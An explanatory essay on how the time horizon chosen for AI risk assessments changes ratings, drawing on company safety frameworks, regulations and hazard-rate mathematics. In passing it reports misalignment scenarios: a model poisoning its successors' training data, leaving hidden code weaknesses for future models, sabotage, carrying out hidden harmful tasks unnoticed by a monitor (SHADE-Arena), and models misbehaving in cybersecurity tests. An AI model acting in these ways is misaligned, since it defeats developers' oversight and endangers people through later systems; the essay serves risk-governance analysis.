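# Choosing time horizons when assessing risks from AI systems that keep improving

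## What a time horizon is in a risk assessment

A risk assessment estimates how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Its time horizon is the future period it covers. Anyone who assesses a risk has to choose one, whether the subject is a dam, a vaccine or a piece of software. The choice is harder for artificial intelligence because the systems keep improving during the assessment, and assessors often don't write down the period they chose.

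Suppose a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot asks its safety team to rate the chatbot's risk. If the team considers only this quarter, it counts harms the current model does to current users, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose, a leaked conversation, or some abusive text. Filters catch most of these, so the team writes "low". If the board then asks about the next ten years, the team has more to consider. Children who learned to write with the chatbot will have grown up. The company will have replaced the model many times, and one of the replacements may be able to help a novice carry out an attack that the current model couldn't help with. The team may well write "high", without having changed its mind about any fact. A reader who sees only "low" or "high" can't tell which period the rating covers.

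### What goes into a rating

Most definitions of risk combine the probability of harm with its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), one of several recent works that start from safety engineering, distinguishes risk in this sense from a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes the same two elements from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards. It also cites Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences.

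Assessors commonly combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a table with one along each side. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, explain how an organisation builds one. It defines a scale for each side, usually with three to five steps, for example from "minor" to "catastrophic" and from "improbable" to "frequent". It then gives each cell a priority and may attach rules to the priorities, such as requiring managers to act on any risk in the corner where severity and likelihood are highest. The likelihood scale also needs a time horizon, for example "within the next year", though this step is easy to skip.

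Calling a hazard "likely" is only meaningful if the assessment states the time horizon. Suppose the hazard is a language model that treats some groups of people worse than others, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* grades as critical in severity because people could be physically or mentally injured. Any single answer is very unlikely to lead to an injury, but over a year of heavy use, an injury somewhere may be close to certain. Two assessors who agree on all of this could still put the hazard at opposite ends of the likelihood scale if one rates a single answer and the other rates a year of use.

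In its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which covers federal computer systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ties likelihood to "a specific time frame", such as the next six months, the next year or the time until some milestone. If an event is almost certain within that period, the assessor may consider how often it will happen instead. But NIST also allows the time frame to be implicit, which leaves the reader to guess the period. The definitions from Guide 51 and from Kaplan and Garrick, as usually quoted, include no time period. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, by contrast defines AI risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour "over a specified time horizon".

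Koessler and Schuett warn that splitting a risk into more entries in a risk matrix lowers each entry's score. They don't apply this to time, but dividing a risk by date has the same effect. A team that separately rates each of the forty quarters in a ten-year period could mark every one "improbable" and never record the risk over the full ten years.

They also suggest that when nobody can estimate likelihood, assessors can rate vulnerability instead, mainly by asking how good the safeguards are. I think this rating still needs a time period, even though it avoids the word "likely".

 

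NIST points out that safeguards tend to become less effective over time and that new weaknesses appear as technologies spread, so a finding of "low vulnerability" also holds only until some date.

### Four durations that share a name

People use "time horizon" for at least four different lengths of time. The table gives an example of each for the chatbot.

| Duration | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
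| Exposure window | The period in which the assessor counts the systems, uses and events that could cause harm | All conversations between January and March |
| Consequence window | The period over which the assessor follows the effects of those systems, uses and events | The exam results, five years later, of pupils who used the chatbot in those months |
| Validity period | How long people may rely on the rating before someone must redo it | Until the company lets the chatbot read users' email |
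| Lead time | The time it takes to put a protective measure in place once someone sees the need | Eight months to build and test an age check |

An assessment's time horizon consists of the exposure window and the consequence window, which can differ greatly in length. If the chatbot leaks medical records for one afternoon, the exposure lasts hours, but the consequences may last for the rest of the patients' lives. NIST gives a similar example from ordinary computer security. A leak about an organisation's current operations can damage those operations immediately, while a leak of its strategic plans damages what it can do later.

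The validity period and the lead time affect what anyone can do with the result, though neither shows how far ahead the assessor looked. NIST calls the validity period the "effectiveness time frame". An assessment that supports a policy change has to stay relevant for a long time, because policy changes slowly. One that supports a stopgap security control may be valid only until the next release of the product that supplies the control. Lead times vary just as much, according to NIST. A configuration change can take effect immediately, while a change of policy or investment can take years.

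Probably the easiest mistake is to let the validity period set the exposure window. A team that redoes its rating every three months may look only three months ahead, assuming it can catch anything later in the next rating. If the chatbot will need an age check that takes eight months to build, the team will first see the need three months before it arises, and the chatbot will run without the check for five months.

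A fifth quantity has almost the same name. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. A two-hour result describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026) also describes the figure as the amount of human labour a model can replace at that success rate. The full name, task-completion time horizon, distinguishes it from the horizon of an assessment, which the assessor chooses and which is not a property of any model.

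### Risks that a short horizon hides

For some harms, the choice of period causes few problems. If a chatbot leaks private data at a steady rate, a reader who knows the period can estimate the risk over a longer or shorter one. Such estimates are harder to make for two other kinds of risk.

An accumulating risk is one whose harm builds up from many small effects rather than a single event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates "accumulative" from "decisive" risks to society, a distinction the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has also drawn. Its examples of accumulative risks include the erosion of shared knowledge, as AI-generated material makes truth harder to tell from fiction, and enfeeblement, as people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. A pupil who lets a chatbot write one essay loses almost nothing, so an assessor who looks at only one school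 term will find many tiny losses and could miss the harm they add up to over a longer period.

Some scoring methods give slow harms even lower scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer's formula that includes speed of onset, so a hazard that "occurs gradually" scores lower than a sudden one, other things being equal. This is reasonable because a slow harm leaves more time to respond, but only if somebody is watching for long enough to notice it. The formula also gives points for permanence, so a harm that is both slow and permanent regains the points it loses for being slow, provided the assessor's consequence window is long enough to show that it is permanent.

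A capability-dependent risk is small or absent until AI systems reach some level of ability. Grey and Segerie's example is a system that writes good code and, with more skill, might write the code to replicate itself. They illustrate this kind of risk with a curve that rises with capability, which they say is not a forecast. If no system in the exposure window can do the dangerous thing, the rating will be near zero, and may be correct. Following the effects of today's model for fifty years wouldn't change that rating. To capture the risk, the assessor has to extend the exposure window to include more capable systems. A long consequence window is more useful for an accumulating risk, where it can reveal a good deal even about a model already on sale.

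A single risk can be of both kinds. Dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly, but probably faster once the chatbot can do all of someone's job.

### A product that doesn't hold still

When engineers assess a bridge, they can expect the same bridge to be there in thirty years. It will rust and carry more traffic, but nobody will replace it with a much stronger one within a few months. A drug changes even less in one respect, because patients next year will take the same molecule that is in this year's trial. In both cases, a long horizon means assessing a known object under changing conditions.

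A deployed AI product has a successor within months. For example, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its log of measurements in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, GPT-5.2 the following February and GPT-5.4 in April. These are the dates METR logged the models, not their release dates, and the log may leave some models out because METR doesn't test everything.

The product can also change without a new name. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, lists some of the ways: further training after the main training run, access to additional tools, or more computing power for each answer. If a company gives its chatbot a web browser in June, parts of its April assessment become obsolete, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

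An assessor has to decide whether to rate a model or the service that runs it. If the rating covers a model, the exposure window closes when the company withdraws that model, and the assessor can test what is being rated. But this excludes capability-dependent risks almost by definition, because they belong to later models. It also splits accumulating risks across successive models, so each rating counts only the few months that model was on sale. Rating the service, whichever model runs it, includes both kinds of risk but requires a forecast about systems that nobody has built.

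Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, complicate the first option. The developer can stop recommending an old model but can't recall copies already downloaded, so the exposure window has no natural end.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Much of the argument about AI risk uses a pair of labels that sound like horizons. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the ways in which researchers had defined "near-term" and "long-term" issues and concluded that the labels run together four separate dimensions:

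- capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future
- certainty: whether people understand the issue fairly well or are speculating
- extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the very largest.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. In their view, only the first two have to do with time, while the other two have more to do with why someone picks one problem over another.

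Prunkl and Whittlestone's best evidence that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix different dimensions is that a single author can switch between them. In a 2017 guide to AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how capable AI is, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. The second definition is very nearly that of a capability-dependent risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone also show the labels causing a misunderstanding. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by pointing out that experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the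 problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

The old labels can be defended if advanced systems are far off, because the four dimensions then usually go together: the systems' effects are further off still, and all of it is uncertain. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the dimensions aren't independent, since someone who cares most about the largest harms may have to put up with more speculation. But "advanced" doesn't specify a date, so if capabilities arrive quickly, a "long-term" issue in Brundage's sense can fall inside a two-year exposure window.

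They think researchers have neglected the reverse case, the lasting effects of systems already in use. They ask whether the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how data-hungry applications will eventually affect privacy norms. These questions fit neither "near-term" nor "long-term" because, in the terms used above, they combine a short exposure window with a long consequence window. They are mostly about accumulating risks.

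Prunkl and Whittlestone were sorting research priorities, not rating risks, so their advice is general. They ask people to say which dimension they mean and to state the assumptions behind their choice. They also recommend more attention to the medium term, and mention five to ten years. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* makes a similar case for five to fifteen years. It bases this on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that the effects of a technology are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. The hope is that a period in between is close enough to current trends for people to prepare, but far enough away that the effects haven't become entrenched. Whether five to fifteen years is that period for AI depends on how fast the systems improve and how long the protective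 measures take, and both differ from one risk to the next.

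## The horizons that companies and governments use now

Most documents that companies and governments use to manage AI risk don't state a period over which they count harm. They usually give a date, the models in use on that date, and a deadline for the next assessment. A reader can work out the exposure window from these, and sometimes the validity period, but seldom how long the assessor followed the effects. A British government register, which covers floods and terrorism as well as technology, does state its periods.

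### Ratings of the models in hand

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly assesses its own catastrophic risks under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for harms on the scale of an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and activities as of a coverage date at most 30 days before publication.

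The report has to cover every model that the public can use on that date. It also has to cover a model that only Anthropic's staff use if the company decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from automated research or from misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions). Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. The policy asks for a "looking forward" part with plans to monitor and reduce the risks, but it doesn't require the company to rate the models that come next.

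Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026. It wanted risk reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model and to stay applicable for several months, which is hard if staff have to work in last-minute changes. The drawback is that a report's information can be about seven months old before the next report replaces it, because a report can appear 30 days after its coverage date and remain the latest one for six months. To limit this, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. When it concludes that an internal model significantly raises the risk, it has 30 days to publish one.

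A risk that depends on AI capabilities can look very small when it is assessed at a single point in time. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considered the risk that AI could automate research in fields such as robotics, cyberwarfare and AI itself, and so upset the balance of power between nations. Anthropic thought that most or all of this work might become automatable "in the next few years", but it rated the risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do the work on its own. The two statements are consistent, since the first is about the next few years and the second is about February. But the summary table, which many readers will not read past, gives no period for this rating or for the other three. The other ratings were "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for known types of chemical and biological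 weapons, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new types.

A rating can also be poorly supported when the exposure window is short. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating, even for Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

The next full report, in August, had a coverage date of 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic is clear that its misalignment rating covers only present models. These include "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than anything the company had released and which it intended to keep for internal use. Mowshowitz would have liked Anthropic to also project the risk from future models and say where it is on course to handle them, though he forgives the omission in a 186-page document.

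The consequence window is much longer than the exposure window. Mowshowitz notes that the August rating includes ways that misalignment now could make later models misaligned. The routes to disaster that Anthropic considered in the February report include a model poisoning its successors' training data and a model leaving hidden weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit. In both cases, today's model would act this year, but the catastrophe would come later, through a system nobody has built yet.

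Anthropic also explained how it weighs such a delayed effect. If sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from the sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. For example, if sabotage raised the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 3%, the extra percentage point would be the harm to count against the present model. The calculation requires a period over which the 2% applies, but the explanation doesn't include one.

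Other assessments of AI companies also state their exposure windows. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report described the state of risk in early summer, mainly using evidence up to 20 August. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and opens with its "assessment window" of 16 February to 16 March. Readers can see from these dates exactly what the assessors looked at, but not whether the results still applied later.

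### What ends a rating early

For its sabotage rating, Anthropic tried to answer that question in February with a table of trigger conditions. On one side are claims that the rating depends on, and on the other are examples of findings that would cast doubt on them unless Anthropic investigated further. They include:

- Anthropic puts a newly fine-tuned model into broad use, even if only among its own staff
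- a new model has reasoning gains equal to at least three months of early-2025 progress at the frontier, compared with Opus 4.6
- developers train a model with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous one
- a model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether it can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing
- fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a model is doing in a setting where it could cause one of the listed disasters.

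Anthropic expected the first condition to apply to nearly every new model, because small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a good deal. The exception was a minor patch that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute. A partial repeat of the tests could be enough to extend the rating to the new model if the results were no worse. How long the sabotage rating stayed valid therefore depended much more on Anthropic's release schedule than on the three to six months in its policy.

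The condition about reasoning uses months as a measure of ability. "Three months of early-2025 progress" is a fixed amount of improvement, and it takes less than three months if developers speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. At the faster pace, three months' worth of improvement would take about six weeks. A rule requiring a redo after three calendar months would have been too slow.

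In April, two months after the February ratings, Anthropic wrote a separate risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz describes as several release cycles ahead of Opus 4.6. Anthropic still called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and added that it would have to speed up its work on protective measures to keep risks low.

Trigger conditions also need tests that can detect the change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer measured increases in ability. If every recent model gets close to full marks, deciding whether a model meets a condition such as "a significant improvement over Opus 4.6" becomes a matter of judgement for people who work for the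 company that wants to use it.

A rating can also change for reasons that have little to do with new models. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from very low to low, which it attributes to increased uncertainty after companies disclosed that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" very low. None of the example conditions quoted above describes an event quite like this, so a list of triggers probably needs to allow for unforeseen events.

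The regular interval has a different basis. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for evaluations every three months, and a year later the company changed this to six. Anthropic (2026) reports that its staff had finished one round three days late, and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work on elicitation, the process of getting a model to show everything it can do. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month rule had also pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. These are good reasons, since a hurried test may miss a dangerous ability, but they concern only how long it takes to do an evaluation well. How long the result stays accurate depends on how quickly the models improve, which is a reason for shorter intervals.

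Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with the gap between evaluations more directly. The first version, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions, including the third, from September 2025, refer to regular evaluations instead. They also use an "alert threshold", which the company sets below the level of ability it considers dangerous. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next tests.

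An alert threshold adds a short forecast to an assessment that would otherwise cover only the present, and the exposure window runs at least until the next evaluation. The lead time determines whether that is far enough. If securing the company's computers against theft of the model takes longer than the gap between tests, the company has to set the threshold even lower, which requires an estimate of how fast its models are improving.

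### Counting what a company expects

Anthropic does look ahead in one part of its policy, the threshold for automated research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and it must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

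Anthropic defines the doubling with an example. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is harder to achieve than doubling the researchers' productivity, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Progress has to be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

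"Observe" covers the models Anthropic has, while "expect" adds models it hasn't built. The policy doesn't limit how far ahead the expected doubling may be. A company that expects a doubling next month and one that expects it in 2029 would both satisfy the wording, although nobody would want them to take the same precautions at the same time. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the threshold a little so that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its reasoning is that a steady trend may simply continue, and the threshold is meant for the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic concedes that this has been difficult to define in a workable way.

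The wording became important in November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a securities filing of 2 November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Anthropic based this statement on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It was still evaluating the data and hadn't concluded that any current model was past the threshold. In a further amendment to the filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

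Outside observers suggested earlier dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the confidential version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold even earlier, by 15 July, the coverage date of the August report. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

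METR's two judgements are consistent because they cover different exposure windows. The rating was about harm from the July models, while the threshold is an early warning about the models that those models might help to build. A board member who read "low" in August as a rating for the coming year would have misunderstood it, and the warning was the part of the policy that could have corrected this.

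It is less clear what a company must do when it meets a threshold only because of what it expects. Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a risk report covers "highly capable" models and omits too much for outsiders to judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. Since the November finding is based on future models, someone could argue that this requirement doesn't yet apply to a report on current ones. A separate commitment in the policy can apply before such a model exists. If Anthropic has developed "or will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. However, "imminently" and "soon" are as open to interpretation as "expect".

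The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses the same danger with two indicators for its highest threshold for AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is a model that amounts to a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. The lagging indicator is much harder to dispute, but waiting for it means letting several months of faster progress go by. Even four months at that speed would bring as much change as 20 months at the 2024 pace. An expectation can give earlier warning, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the company's internal data.

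### Dates for levels not yet reached

Governments have borrowed much from the companies' frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU code of practice goes further than the company frameworks by asking for dates.

A company that signs the code defines systemic risk tiers, levels of risk against which it judges its models. Under Measure 1.1, it also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

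Such an estimate can change how a company should respond to a rating. Suppose a company's best model is in tier two, and the company expects to exceed that tier in four to ten months. If the safeguards for tier three take eight months to build, the company has reason to start now. It would not see this from the tier-two rating alone, even though that rating is correct.

How useful the date is depends on the tiers, which each company defines for itself. A company with a few broad tiers could truthfully say that the next tier is years away while its models became much more dangerous within the current one. Two companies with equally capable models could also give very different dates because they set the boundary at different levels of ability.

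The code allows companies to draw on forecasts and surveys that they produce together with other providers, and a taskforce discussed such pooled forecasts at a meeting in March 2026. Pooling has some appeal for companies because rivals and investors can get a good idea of what a developer has in training from its own estimate, but learn less from a combined figure. Pooling could also correct for a company that is unusually optimistic about its own models or unusually keen to seem harmless. But "the next tier" means something different at each company, so before combining their dates, forecasters would have to agree on a particular ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

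Outsiders may not see the estimates. Companies send their frameworks to the EU AI Office, and the code requires them to publish a summary only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. Anthropic's filing of 2 November gave the public something similar, but "imminently" is much vaguer than a range of months, and the company disclosed it because of a share sale.

The code sets more conventional validity periods. Companies review their frameworks at least once a year. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. They also choose trigger points for lighter tests during a model's development, and may define these by elapsed time, by the computing power used in training, or by the tools and users the model has access to.

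### Two years, five years and no fixed period

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a confidential government assessment. It estimates how likely a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk is to occur within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorist and cyber attacks, and within five years for accidents and natural hazards.

A shorter period makes sense for attacks, since an attacker's aims and weapons can change much faster than a river's behaviour. But the likelihoods of attacks and floods then can't be compared directly, because a 5% chance of an attack within two years is a considerably higher yearly risk than a 5% chance of a flood within five. Readers can correct for this because the register states both periods.

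AI doesn't fit easily into the register, which covers acute risks, meaning distinct events that may need an emergency response. A cyber attack carried out with AI belongs there, under the two-year period, but the government treats AI in general as a chronic risk, one that gradually weakens the economy, communities or national security. In July 2025 it published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which describes 26 such risks, including AI, but doesn't place them on the register's matrix of likelihood and impact.

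The separate analysis means that accumulating risks aren't assessed over a two- or five-year period in which they would look trivial. However, it also means that an official with one budget can't compare the size of a chronic risk with that of a flood. Capability-dependent risks are even harder to place. An attack that will become possible only with the models of 2029 is outside a two-year period that began in 2025, and it doesn't fit among the accumulating risks because it would happen all at once. A later edition of the register could include it when the models are closer, but by then it may be too late for any measure that takes a long time to prepare.

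### Harms that the definitions leave out

A document can limit its consequence window through its definition of harm, without mentioning time. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a category of severe risk only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to undo it. A slow harm can therefore qualify only if it is irreversible. If people came to depend on AI, for example, a company might not be able to tell whether their loss of skills was irreversible until a generation had grown up without those skills.

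California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is narrower. In force since January 2026, it defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that led to one serious injury a week would exceed 50 in a year without meeting the definition, because each injury would be a separate incident. A longer exposure window would not change this. Anthropic avoids the problem in its policy by using "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addressing the legal definition elsewhere.

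SB 53 sets validity periods by requiring large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule, and publish a report when they release a new model. The law doesn't set a period over which a developer has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so one company could assess the risk over the next quarter and another over the next decade.

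NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, leaves the choice of time horizon to the organisation that uses it. NIST warns that an assessment early in a system's life may give a different result from a later one, and that some risks stay hidden at first and grow as the system changes. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI adds that harm may come suddenly or over a long time, and mentions the slow effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. This advice is sound, but NIST does not ask in either document for the "specific time frame" that its 2012 guide for computer systems attached to likelihood.

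### The periods side by side

The table uses the versions described above. "Open" means that the document sets no period.

| Document | Exposure window | Consequence window | Validity period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and risk reports | Models in use on the coverage date; the automated-research threshold also counts expected progress | Open; includes effects through later models | Three to six months, or less if a much more capable model arrives |
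| OpenAI's framework (2025) | The model or system under assessment | Open, but the harm must be immediate or irreversible | Until a new model or a significant change |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Current models, with a margin up to the next evaluation | Open | Until the next regular evaluation |
| EU code of practice | The model throughout its life, plus an estimated date for exceeding the highest tier reached | Open | Six months for reports on the most capable models; one year for the framework |
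| UK National Risk Register | Two years for malicious risks, five years for others | Varies with the scenario | Until the next edition |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Open | Long term, with no common end date | Until the next edition |
| California's SB 53 | Models the developer releases or uses internally | Open, but limited to single incidents | One year for the framework; normally three months for summaries on internal use |
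| NIST's AI framework | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses |

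## How the length of the horizon changes a rating: the mathematics

To compare a two-year rating with a five-year one, a reader has to convert a probability over one period into a probability over another. Actuaries and engineers have a formula for this that is easy to use when the danger is steady. When the danger grows, the answer depends heavily on how fast the assessor assumes it grows. For some slow harms, the short rating is zero and can't be converted into a longer one.

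### From a hazard rate to a probability

The formula starts from the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a harm occurs now, given that it hasn't occurred yet. (This is not the safety engineers' "hazard".) Write $h(t)$ for the hazard rate at time $t$. Over a very short interval $dt$, the probability of harm is about $h(t)\,dt$, so the probability of getting through unharmed is about $1 - h(t)\,dt$. Getting through a whole horizon of length $H$ means getting through every one of these intervals, so the probabilities multiply. The logarithm of $1 - x$ is close to $-x$ when $x$ is small, so the logarithm of the whole product is minus the sum of all the small hazards. That gives

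$$P(H) = 1 - e^{-\Lambda(H)}, \qquad \Lambda(H) = \int_0^H h(t)\,dt,$$

where $P(H)$ is the probability that the harm occurs within the horizon and $\Lambda(H)$ is the cumulative hazard. Engineers use the same formula for the chance that a flood overtops a dyke at some point in the dyke's life.

The sum of the yearly rates, called the cumulative hazard, overstates the probability that the harm occurs within the horizon. At a constant 2% a year, the cumulative hazard over ten years is 0.20 but the probability is 18%, because the sum counts the risk in year eight even in cases where the harm has already happened in year three. The gap is negligible when the sum is small but becomes large as the sum grows, since the sum can exceed one and a probability can't.

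The formula also shows how much risk a small monthly limit can allow over a year. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies, gives the example of a rule requiring companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.) A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives an 11% chance of catastrophe. With three such companies, the chance would be 30%.

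### Three risks over one, five and ten years

Suppose the chatbot company has three risks to rate, all equally bad if they happen. The numbers are invented.

- Risk A is a large leak of users' records, with a constant hazard rate of 2% a year.
- Risk B is an attack that a novice carries out with the chatbot's help. Its hazard rate is only 0.1% a year at the start but doubles every year as the company replaces the model.
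- Risk C is pupils' dependence on the chatbot. It is a stock of harm that gains one unit a year and loses 5% of itself a year, as some pupils relearn what they had lost. It becomes serious at 7 units.

For A, the cumulative hazard is simply $0.02H$. For B, the hazard rate is $0.001 \times 2^t$, which adds up to $0.001\,(2^H - 1)/\ln 2$. C needs a different calculation because it involves no chance event. Its stock $X$ changes at the rate $1 - 0.05X$, so the losses grow with the stock until, at 20 units, they would cancel the gains. Starting from zero, the stock after $t$ years is

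$$X(t) = 20\,(1 - e^{-0.05t}),$$

which reaches 7 after 8.6 years.

| Risk | Within one year | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leak | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18% |
| B: attack | 0.14% | 4.4% | 77% |
| C: dependence | 0 (stock 1.0) | 0 (stock 4.4) | Certain (stock 7.9) |

On a one-year horizon, the company would rank the leak first, the attack a distant second and dependence last. On a ten-year horizon, the order is reversed.

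The five-year column is probably the most misleading, because five years sounds like a long time to look ahead. The attack's hazard rate overtakes the leak's after 4.3 years, and by the end of year five it is 3.2% a year against 2%. But the leak's hazard rate was higher in the earlier years, so its total probability stays above the attack's until about six and a half years. A five-year rating therefore still rates the leak more than twice as high, even though the attack is by then the more pressing danger.

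Dependence gets no weight on either of the shorter horizons, although the stock is more than halfway to the serious level after five years. Its ten-year probability is 100% only because the serious level is assumed to be exactly 7 units, which nobody would know in practice. If the level is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 9 units, the ten-year probability falls to 72%, slightly below the attack's, and the five-year probability stays at zero.

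Unequal follow-up periods can also reverse a ranking in real data. *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders* sorted critical-care patients with an irregular heartbeat into six groups. In one group 11.1% of patients died while under observation, and in another 29.1% did. Yet the first group's hazard of death was 2.64 times as high as the second's. The researchers had followed the first group for a median of 5.3 days and the second for 855, so they had observed most of the first group only in the early days, when the risk of death was high. The short follow-up also made the first group's one-year mortality hard to estimate. The researchers put it at 51%, but the data were consistent with anything from 10% to 94%.

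A risk quoted "per year" still depends on the horizon. The attack's hazard rate averages 0.14% a year over the first year but nearly 15% a year over ten years. Medical statisticians who summarise patients' survival with an average hazard also have to choose a cut-off time. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* advises them to choose one that is clinically relevant and, ideally, to write it into the study's protocol beforehand. *Standardised survival probabilities* argues for reporting probabilities at fixed points in time, because a single hazard ratio for a whole study can mislead if the ratio changes during the study.

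### When a long horizon reports only the assumed growth

The ten-year figure of 77% for the attack assumes ten doublings in a row, and the company has seen none of them yet, so the ten-year rating is not necessarily the most accurate. The next table keeps the starting hazard at 0.1% a year and changes only how the hazard develops afterwards.

| How the attack's hazard rate changes | One year | Five years | Ten years |
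|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 0.22% | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| Doubles every year | 0.14% | 4.4% | 77% |
| Doubles every two years | 0.12% | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| Doubles every three years | 0.11% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
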